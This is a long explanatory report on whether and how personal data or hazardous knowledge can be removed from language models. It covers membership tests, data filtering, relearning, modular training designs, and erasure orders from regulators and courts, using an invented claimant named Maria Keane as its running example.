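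*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested such methods on Pythia, a family of open models whose training order is public. It used versions of the models saved more than 95% of the way through their first pass over the training data, and compared text they had already been trained on with text that came later in the pass. The two groups were similar enough that classifiers with no access to the models couldn't tell them apart. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no method was significantly better than chance overall.

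It is hard to tell whether a large model was trained on a particular text, for two main reasons. First, large models are usually trained on each text only a few times among an enormous number of others, so *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one text leaves a weaker signal. Second, the question can be unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target", because a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. If a developer deleted a newspaper's copy of an interview but kept a slightly edited reprint, both "yes" and "no" would be misleading answers.

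A test's false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that it wrongly flags. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, criticise existing methods for often wrongly flagging such texts. Even a low rate can be a problem for a claimant. In the best result in *CheckMIABench*, on the smallest model, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% caught about 2.5% of the texts that were in the training data, which is 2.5 times what chance would give. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a text, and 100 of those texts were used in training. The test would correctly flag two or three and wrongly flag nine. If Keane's text were among those flagged, the chance that the developer had used it would be about 22%.

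The test would be even less useful for checking whether a developer had complied, because a developer that had deleted nothing would pass 97.5% of the time. Submitting all 68 documents wouldn't solve the problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 50%, assuming the errors are independent. The test may work better on heavily repeated texts, but a claimant could usually get the model to recite those passages, which is much stronger evidence.

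### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can try to exclude a whole topic before training, even though nobody can list all the documents behind a capability. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of their filter deleted all the flagged documents, more than 8% of the collection. In the other version, for the final stage of training, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, were no worse at other subjects.

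The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier studies had undone methods applied after training within a few hundred steps. When the researchers instead used ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models learned no hazardous biology, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's intermediate numbers for unwanted text. The Wikipedia text did not supply the hazardous information, so the models treated with circuit breaking must have still contained it.

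Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less favourable result for filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then trained the models on medical research papers. They counted how many tokens of this training each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures are for their largest model.

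| Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but that wouldn't be enough to answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions about specific facts. The models also differed in size and subject. Neither result shows how durable filtering is in general.

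The treatment in the last row makes it hard to use resistance to relearning as proof of removal. Every 50 steps, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted normal training for one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Those documents therefore influenced the final parameters, but only by training the model to predict them less well. This model took the longest to relearn medicine, while a model that had never processed the documents relearned it about 20 times faster. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

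Filtering also depends on where someone draws the boundary of a topic. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. With either filter, mislabelled articles can slip through.

### When someone supplies the missing fact

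A model that has lost a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered about as readily as other models. Circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, did stop models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences held when models were trained further on the topic and also given an abstract in the prompt.

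Bogen and colleagues call this "ununlearning", a term from earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues. It would happen easily in Keane's case. If a chatbot can search the web and the newspaper still has the interview online, the chatbot will find it and report that she was born in Cork. Retraining the model without any of her 68 documents would not change that answer. She would have to ask the newspaper to remove the interview, or get the developer to exclude the page from the chatbot's searches.

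Assistants that store memories of their users have the same problem. In an audit described in the survey by Xu and colleagues, researchers planted invented secrets in 50 long chat histories. When they deleted the original messages but not the assistant's summaries, the leakage rate was still about 20% in the worst-affected part of the memory. Rewriting the summaries halved that rate, and deleting everything reduced it to zero. In another study in the survey, researchers deleted 100 items from a medical assistant's memory and also updated its parameters. Searches of the memory no longer found any of the items, but the assistant still answered 73% of the related questions correctly.

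### The case for testing outputs

Output tests are still useful, because most of the harm that Keane has reason to fear would come through outputs, such as a stranger getting her address from a chatbot. Proof that a model's parameters retain nothing from her documents would help her little if the model still gave out her address after a search. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough for some legal purposes, and that it may matter whether the information appears in normal use or only after an unusual attack.

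Some of the recovery experiments are also less alarming for an individual than they sound. Someone who retrains a model on Keane's interview already has the interview and doesn't need the model to get it. This argument is weaker for a capability, since a little training on public papers might restore far more than those papers contain. The argument doesn't apply to compression or random sampling, which companies use in ordinary service. A developer that tests only the full-size model and then runs a compressed one hasn't tested the model it runs.

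A company can repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, memory or search tool of a chatbot that runs only on its own servers, but it can't do that when people download a model and change their own copies. Someone who trains a copy further on text unrelated to Keane, such as recipes or legal contracts, might end up with a model that outputs her address again.

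## Can models be built so that a named source can be taken out?

Unlearning methods usually start from a finished model, in which every document has shifted the same parameters. A developer could instead plan for removal before training, by confining each source's effect to a known part of the model. A duty to erase could then name the source, and the developer could delete or retrain that part. Researchers have tried several designs, which differ in what can be removed.

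| Design | What a developer can take out | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for random shares of the data | Any listed record, by retraining one model | An image classifier |
| Modules trained by separate data owners | One owner's whole dataset | 37 billion parameters |
| Steering labelled content into reserved parameters | A topic or behaviour | 32 billion parameters, in fine-tuning |
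| Memorisation sinks | A passage or an article | 1.7 billion parameters |
| A searchable store outside the model | A document | Already common in chatbots |

### Sharded training

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the training set at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' outputs by vote. Each record is in only one shard, so removing it means retraining only that shard's model. Because that model is retrained without the record, the result meets the strict definition of unlearning, which requires the same outcome as retraining the whole system without the record.

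With 20 shards, removing one record means retraining on 5% of the data. The developer can reduce the retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time and saving the model before each addition. Retraining then restarts from the last version saved before the record was added. With 50 slices per shard, removing one record takes on average about 3.4% of the computation of full retraining, but the developer has to store 1,000 saved versions.

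The saving shrinks quickly when a request covers several records. If K records are spread at random over S shards, the expected share of the data in affected shards is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

For the invented case of Maria Keane, the locksmith with 68 documents in a training set, 20 shards give these results before any saving from slices:

| Request | Shards affected | Data to retrain on | Speed-up over full retraining |
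|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 1 | 5% | 20 times |
| The 18 documents that Keane supplied | About 12 | 60% | 1.7 times |
| All 68 documents | Between 19 and 20 | 97% | Almost none |

Requests from different people add up in the same way. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage disappears once a batch contains more than about three requests per shard, or 60 requests for 20 shards. In their experiments, which included the saving from slices, the speed-up was 2.45 times for 18 requests on a set of house-number photographs.

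Sharding also makes the system less accurate, because each model learns from less data. The loss was under two percentage points on house numbers and shopping records. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, the share of pictures whose right label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Processing 39 requests there was only 1.36 times faster. In a test with ten shards and another set of pictures, starting from a model already trained on public pictures reduced the loss to less than one point, but removing anything the starting model learned then takes a lot of computation.

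A language model would probably lose more accuracy than the shopping classifier did. If only one document mentions the length of a minor river, only one of the 20 models can learn it, and the other 19 can outvote that model.

Grouping records helps if the developer can predict who will ask for erasure. If all 68 of Keane's documents were in one shard, removing them would mean retraining on 5% of the data instead of 97%. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a 2024 expert report for the EDPB, Shrishak suggests putting the data that people are most likely to want erased in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company whose users in three countries made requests at different rates. Grouping the data by those rates reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that people whom models treat unfairly may ask for erasure more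 often, and that grouping their data could make predictions about them worse.

SISA is comparatively easy to inspect. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that a regulator could audit the code, since the separation between shards guarantees the result if the developer runs that code honestly. As with certified removal, the guarantee doesn't cover copies missing from the list.

### Modules from separate owners

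A newspaper might want to contribute its archive to a model and be able to withdraw it later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a model for this purpose. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of model in which each layer has several interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output of such a layer is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Mᵢ(x)

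where Mᵢ is expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it for input x.

Developers usually train all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside it on their own data, as well as the row of numbers that determines when the router uses that expert. The developer then combines the experts without training them jointly. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its row. The remaining experts were never trained on that data, so the developer doesn't have to correct them.

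The full version combined a public model with experts for seven sets of data, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers. It had 37 billion parameters, of which it used 20 billion at a time. Shi and colleagues measured the cost of keeping owners apart on a smaller version with four experts:

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
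| Joint training, all the data and twice the computation | 51.5 |

Separate training therefore did not reduce performance for a fixed amount of computation, but joint training with twice as much computation could do better. Removing the news expert from the full model made it worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on unrelated tasks.

They also tried to extract documents from the mathematics set by giving the model the first 32 tokens of each and sampling ten continuations. They recovered 0.7% of the documents with the mathematics expert in place, and 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on the set. Most of the documents recovered from the public model had beginnings that made the rest predictable.

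Removing an expert doesn't remove information that other experts or the public model learned elsewhere. The news set in this experiment came from a program that sorted web pages by type, so any article it misclassified could have stayed in the public data. Reddit users also quote newspapers. If the newspaper wants to withdraw only the Keane interview, the developer has to retrain the news expert without it. For FlexOlmo, that would mean processing about 50 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillion used to train the public model.

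### Steering content into reserved parameters

Data owners can't train separate modules for a topic such as virology, because documents about it come from many sources. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead controls which parameters each piece of text can change. The developer reserves a region of the model for the topic. Training on text labelled with that topic changes the reserved region and blocks or reduces changes to selected parts of the rest of the model. After training, the developer deletes the region.

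They tested this on a model with 700 million parameters by choosing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the region damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on virology texts and 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers also retrained the model on two virology texts, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text, which suggests it had regained much of its knowledge of virology but not all of it.

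Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, blocks the changes more strictly. Labelled text can change only the parameters in the reserved region, and the region is switched off during training on some of the other text so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. In an attempt to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the region took up one of 32 attention heads (units that relate tokens to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. The finished model was about as good on general topics as an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation.

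Restoring this model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of further training on a mixture of biology and other text, the same number as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. It took only 50 steps for a model altered with RMU after training.

These methods can usefully catch some text that nobody labelled. Once a region of the model has begun to handle a topic, the model tends to use that region for unlabelled text on the topic, and training on that text tends to change that region most. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured this with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, from which the researchers wanted to remove Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, all of which a filter relying on the labels would have left in the training data. After they deleted the Spanish region, the rest of the model predicted Spanish as well as if it had trained normally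 on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

Later work scaled up the method and gave each topic its own module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, for example to give virologists a version that the public can't use. In models with up to five billion parameters, switching a module off gave results close to those of a model trained without that module's data. In a much smaller model with 20 modules, trained on children's stories, the shared part did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 88% of the computation.

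The separation isn't always complete. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a model that keeps hazardous knowledge in removable experts, but its developers still apply a light round of RMU after removing them, presumably because some of the knowledge had ended up elsewhere in the model.

### Memorisation sinks

The same approach works badly for individual passages. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried confining repeated passages to reserved neurons, the small computing units in a layer. The model became worse because its other neurons learned nothing from the repeated text, which contained useful examples of ordinary language. The other neurons also came to depend on the reserved ones, so deleting the reserved neurons did further damage.

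Their alternative trains the shared neurons on every passage, and also switches on a small set of "sink" neurons that is always the same for that passage. Each time the passage recurs, training pushes both groups equally towards memorising it. Other text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons have memorised, but it disturbs the sinks much less because they are switched off most of the time. Once the sinks can reproduce the passage, the error is small, so further training does little to make the shared neurons memorise it as well.

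In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on unseen text. General quality didn't decline. The researchers hadn't yet tested whether someone could deliberately extract the passages. The method also requires every copy of a passage to have the same label. It tolerated errors in about 10% of the labels but worked much less well with errors in 50%.

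A successor makes individual articles removable. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determines which 100 sinks it uses. When an article's sinks were turned off, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those also found in other articles, much as a model retrained without the article would. Gradient ascent and NPO, which alter a finished model, damaged the model's knowledge of both kinds of fact at similar rates.

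There are two ways to switch off an article's sinks. The developer can stop the model from using that combination of sinks, but this only suppresses the article, because the parameters don't change and anyone with a copy of the model and the title could work out the combination and turn it back on. Setting the article's 100 sinks to zero is permanent, but about 75,000 articles share each sink. If each removal zeroes a random 100 of the 8,000 sinks, about half of them are gone after 55 removals.

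### Documents outside the model

A developer can avoid much of this by training the model only on text that nobody is likely to withdraw, such as very old books, and keeping everything else out of the parameters, in a searchable store that the system consults while answering. Deleting the Keane interview would then take moments, and the developer could also delete a single paragraph.

Some simpler systems already work almost entirely this way. Shrishak points to shopping recommenders that look for customers with similar purchases and suggest what those customers bought. Such a system works from stored records, so deleting a customer's records can remove that customer's influence exactly. A language model can't rely on stored records quite as much, because it has to learn grammar and reasoning from some text, and that text shapes its parameters.

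The drawback is that the system depends on its search. It can easily answer where Keane was born if the search finds the interview. It will do worse on a question such as how locksmiths' training has changed since 1950, because the answer might require hundreds of documents and the search returns only ten.

Deletion from the store is complete only if the developer also clears what the system made from the document, such as the search index and cache entries that Xu and colleagues mention. The chatbot may also find the interview again on the open web.

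### Why a publisher is easier to remove than a person

A developer knows which website each document came from when it downloads the document, so it can give all of a newspaper's articles the same label without reading them and assign them to one shard or module. Keane's 68 documents come from newspapers, courts, directories and her own posts. To remove her from a model divided by publisher, the developer would have to retrain every module that was trained on any of these documents, or delete those modules and lose everything else those publishers supplied.

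Giving Keane her own module wouldn't solve this. In the Wikipedia design, every document belongs to exactly one source, but most of Keane's documents are also about other people. If the interview were in Keane's module, removing that module would also remove the information about her apprentice. If it were in his, her module would be missing the interview.

Memorisation sinks create a further problem when a person asks for erasure. Suppose 20 articles with different labels all mention that Keane was born in Cork. Because the fact recurs, the shared neurons learn it. That helps when a newspaper withdraws one article, since the model should keep what it could have learned from the other 19. But if Keane asks for all 20 to be removed, switching off their sinks may leave her birthplace in the shared neurons, whereas retraining without the articles could remove it. The Wikipedia experiment tested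 the removal of single articles, so it doesn't show how well the design would handle her request.

Timing is also harder for people than for publishers. SISA needs only a record of which shard each document went to, so a claimant can make a request at any time, though late requests take a lot of computation. The other training designs need labels that match the eventual request. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates in a trillion-token collection support that output. A developer knows even less before training, when it has no request.

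The developer could guess which topics will cause trouble, as Roland and colleagues did with virology. Unlabelled text also tends to use the right region, which would make up for some mistakes. This is much less likely to work for Keane, whose few documents share hardly any vocabulary apart from her name. To label private individuals in advance, the developer would need an index of everyone in its training data, including millions of people who will never ask for erasure.

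### Use in deployed models

At the end of 2026, no large deployed model was publicly known to rely on sharding, withdrawable modules, gradient routing or memorisation sinks for erasure. Anyone can download FlexOlmo, but it is a research model. In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) described its experiments as the largest with gradient routing that its authors knew of. The experiments used models with eight billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, and added the removable parts to models already trained by other methods.

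Developers that accept removal requests can leave the material out of later versions. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model for English and Italian, gives copyright holders an email address and promises to exclude their data from "future model iterations", which leaves the current version unchanged.

Searchable stores are the exception, since many chatbots use them. But developers generally add the store to a model that has already trained on much of the web, possibly including the same documents.

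## What have regulators and courts ordered so far?

Large deployed models generally have no part that a developer could remove to honour Maria Keane's request, so regulators and courts have mostly ordered companies to delete things that are easier to identify. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete whole models. A settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic covers the deletion of source files, and European courts have made Google remove links from search results. Authorities dealing with information inside a model have generally accepted measures short of removing it.

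### Whole models

Lawyers call the FTC's remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces it to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data illegally. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, explained the remedy by saying that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or any algorithm it developed with them.

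| Company and year | What it had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the Facebook data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from its app's users |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | The same, for personal information from children who used a weight-loss app |
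| Rite Aid, 2023 | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos |
| Avast, 2024 | Products and algorithms derived from users' browsing data |

The wording for WW and Kurbo comes from *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), an article by the law firm Wiley, and the description for Avast comes from the FTC's announcement.

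These definitions depend on how a company developed a model, not on what the model now contains. The FTC therefore doesn't have to decide whether parameters hold personal data or whether anyone can extract that data. But a company can't comply by unlearning. If Everalbum had altered a face recognition model until no test could detect its users' photos in it, the company would still have developed the model using those photos. Only a new model trained without them would fall outside the definition. The Munich court's order against Suno, which named six compositions, left the company more choice about what to do to its model.

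The definitions also set no minimum share of the training data. "In part" covers a model whether the data made up half of its training set or a billionth. An order with this wording about Keane's 68 documents would require deleting the whole model, including everything it had learned from other people. The wording is less harsh for a company such as Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and trained face recognition models on its users' pictures.

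The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts within 30 days. Within 90 days, the company also had to delete the models, along with the face embeddings (lists of numbers calculated from pictures of a face) of users who had not expressly consented to them by then. Each embedding belongs to one person, so the company could keep those of users who consented before the deadline and delete the rest, but it had to delete the models regardless of any user's consent.

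### A sworn statement as proof

For each of the three deletions, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later it had to file a report on its compliance with the whole order. The FTC could also demand records within ten days, interview staff who agreed, and pose as a customer. The order, which was to last at least 20 years, didn't require a technical test.

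The FTC published the compliance report at the request of a privacy group, the World Privacy Forum (*FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*). By then Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. The company addressed all three deletion duties in one sentence, confirming that it had sent the required statements on time. It added that it had trained the technology it was selling without data from the Ever app, using public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area.

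Mintz treats this report as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. They probably have, since a false statement would have been a crime. But the evidence is the company's own statement, and deleting the old models may have had little effect on its business if its products no longer depended on them.

WW and Kurbo had the same 90-day deadline and had to provide the same kind of sworn statement. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, had to confirm deletion in writing. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*, it also had to identify, inform and instruct third parties that had received the material. The FTC's summary also lists a yearly certification by the chief executive. Rite Aid had to hire independent assessors, but their job was to examine its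 information security, not to look for surviving models.

No technical test of any of these deletions appears to be public. An inspector would only need to check whether the model's files still existed, not probe the model for traces of a photo, as a test of unlearning would. Success is easy to define, but nobody can search every backup drive, and the company needs training records to identify which models used the data.

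The FTC has recently become less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option. On the same day in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas that required no deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data also required none.

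The face recognition company Clarifai nevertheless says it deleted about three million user photos that OkCupid had passed to it in 2014, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC in April 2026. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai therefore made its statement about the models to a politician with no order to enforce, not in the reported certification to the FTC.

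### Source files

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued the company that makes Claude. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that this didn't excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and its copies of those files, except where the law required it to keep them.

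The settlement didn't require Anthropic to delete, retrain or alter any model. This fits the ruling, in which the judge found fault with how Anthropic acquired and kept the books, not with training. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct and none about outputs, so an author whose book a Claude model recites could still sue over the recitation.

Of the duties in this area, destroying pirated files is the closest to ordinary file deletion. Software can calculate a short fingerprint for each pirated file and search the company's storage for matches. Converting a book to plain text for training changes its fingerprint, so the search also needs records of what engineers did with the files. Even a perfect search would not show what the models retain. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and destroying the source files would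 not have changed their result.

### Search results

The best-known orders about outputs concern search engines. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices that Mario Costeja González's property was being auctioned to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that a search engine may be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online.

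The unit is a searched name paired with a web address that must not appear in the results. Costeja González could check compliance himself by searching for his name.

*Google v CNIL* (2019) was about how complete the removal had to be. Google had removed links only from the European versions of its site, so anyone in Paris could open the American version and find them. The French data protection authority, CNIL, wanted removal worldwide and fined Google €100,000. Google had offered to hide the links from users in the claimant's country, whichever version they used.

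The Court held that EU law requires removal across the EU but not worldwide. Where necessary, Google must add measures that at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the name. This standard tolerates some failures, such as a user in Paris who uses widely available software to appear to be in New York, but the Court didn't say how many such users would be too many. It left French judges to decide whether Google's location check was good enough. In 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled the fine because CNIL had demanded worldwide removal, so the case ended without anyone measuring how well the check worked.

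A chatbot has no equivalent of the web address. It can use thousands of different sentences to state that Costeja González once had debts, even in answer to questions that don't contain his name, and it may do so on one try in fifty. "Seriously discourage" would be a workable standard for chatbots only if someone specified which questions to ask and how often to ask them.

### What authorities have accepted for AI models

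Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. In April the authority set conditions for restoring the service. One required OpenAI to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

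OpenAI replied that correction was impossible for the time being and set up a procedure for requesting erasure. The authority let ChatGPT return at the end of the month. It thus accepted erasure as the easier alternative to correction. Erasure is easier than correction in a database, but it is doubtful that this holds for a model. A year later, according to noyb's complaint about a wrong birthday, OpenAI could only block the information. The Italian conditions included no test for distinguishing blocking from erasure.

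In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign but not to delete or retrain a model. It passed the file to the Irish authority because OpenAI had by then set up its European headquarters in Ireland. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

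CNIL has gone furthest in saying what a developer should do. It recommends output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, which Graßhoff and colleagues understand as an emergency measure. But a single request will hardly ever justify a training run that costs tens of millions of euros, so for the largest models, filters could easily become the usual response.

The guidance leaves the proof to the developer, and Graßhoff and colleagues find no standard way to verify approximate unlearning. They also point out a conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to remain accurate. A developer whose model becomes less accurate after unlearning could cite that law as a reason to stop.

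The expert report by Shrishak, which the EDPB published in January 2025, is stricter about methods but isn't binding, because it gives only its author's views. Shrishak considers it effective to delete the model and retrain without the person's data, or to use one of a few exact methods such as sharding, but concludes that approximate methods lack strong guarantees.

Shrishak also considers membership inference unreliable as a test of unlearning, since a well-built model may resist it from the beginning.

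The report distinguishes four units a request might target: a sample, such as one photo of a person; a feature, such as a personal characteristic that appears in many people's records; a class, such as the category that a face recognition system assigns to one person; and a client, which is a participant that trained part of a shared model on its own data. The class is the most convenient for a claimant because it corresponds to a person, but a language model has no such class for Keane. Even where a class exists, the methods for removing it act on the model's ability to recognise that person, without deleting each photo's influence.

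Shrishak describes a compromise for developers who receive many requests. The developer trains with differential privacy, deletes each claimant's data from its files immediately, and retires the model when enough requests have accumulated. It then trains the next model without any of the deleted data. Each claimant eventually gets a real removal, but someone has to decide how many requests are enough, and Shrishak doesn't give a number.

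Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires organisations to delete personal information on their own initiative in several situations, such as when they have achieved their purpose or the person withdraws consent. If deletion is technically hard, the same article requires them to stop all processing except storing the information and keeping it secure.

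This rule is sensible for a backup tape, which a company can lock away. It is much more demanding for a model, if the model's parameters count as storing Keane's information. Using those parameters to answer questions goes beyond storage, so on a literal reading the developer would have to take the model out of service. On a more lenient reading, it could keep the model running and block answers about her. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services seem to give the lenient reading some support, at least for illegal content, because they require a provider to stop generating it and correct the problem by measures such as further training. Companies audit their own compliance with the privacy law, and since May 2025 those with data on more than ten million people have had to do so at least every two years. No published decision appears to have applied Article 47 to a model's parameters.

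### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All these measures assume that the company receiving the order controls the model. This holds for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for Meta's Llama models, which people had downloaded more than a billion times by March 2025.

Graßhoff and colleagues call the later versions "models in the dark". For example, one company might adapt a published model for customer service, and another might build that version into an email program. Each company usually knows only its immediate supplier and customers. Keane might complain to the email company, but it has no training data and may not know which model it is using. If she complains to the first developer, personal data may already have spread to any number of later versions.

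The GDPR's requirements depend on how the developer distributed the model:

| Distribution | What the developer must do about other holders |
|---|---|
| Nobody else receives the model | Nothing, apart from updating its own copy |
| Selected companies receive it | Tell each of them about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Anyone can download it | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers, given the cost and available technology |

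When a developer has given its model to selected companies, CNIL expects it to send them an updated version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only that version. This can work with twenty business customers, but for a model with 70 billion parameters, each update would be a file of about 140 gigabytes. A company that had fine-tuned the old version would also have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new one.

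Nobody has a list of the people who downloaded a public model and later passed it on. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that developers could build in an update mechanism, as with ordinary software, but they doubt that anyone could enforce its use. Someone who wants the old version can keep it.

An update can harm the person who asked for it, because anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them. Studies that Graßhoff and colleagues cite have used such comparisons to work out whether someone's data had been removed, and in some cases to reconstruct the data. Someone curious about Keane would learn more from both versions than from the old one alone.

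American orders have the same limit. The Everalbum order binds the company, its staff, and anyone acting with them who has notice of it. If Everalbum had published its models, the order would not have required a stranger who had already downloaded one to delete it. Rite Aid's duty to instruct third parties extends further, but only to recipients the company can identify.

### Unlearning as a remedy

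In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) consider unlearning as an alternative to these blunt orders and find it a useful partial remedy. They start from the principle that a remedy should be proportionate to the violation. They cite the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who would have courts weigh how culpable the company was, how much the data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy was available.

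They also think unlearning can be too mild a remedy. A company that trains on illegal data, gains customers and later unlearns the data has still benefited, and traces of the data may continue to improve its product. Unlearning therefore can't replace fines or the duty to collect data lawfully.

Hutson and colleagues maintain that filters and training a model to refuse don't satisfy a duty to erase, because the information stays in the parameters. An order may still require these measures if it describes them as control of outputs. This position is stricter than CNIL's fallback. The two agree on what a filter does but disagree on whether a developer that can't afford more has done enough.

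They expect regulators to be pragmatic about how complete unlearning must be. An authority might accept reasonable efforts with the best available methods if a model no longer predictably outputs a person's information. It would probably reject a model that still gives out the person's exact home address.

One proposed settlement order would require the company to remove the data from the model as far as feasible, and to delete the model in part or in full if it can't do so by a deadline. The order would name permitted methods and require evidence, such as test results from before and after the removal, or a record that lets an auditor repeat the retraining. The company would also have to list any derived models and repair or retrain them. During an investigation, officials could ask whether the company can remove a consumer's data at all, and if not, why not.

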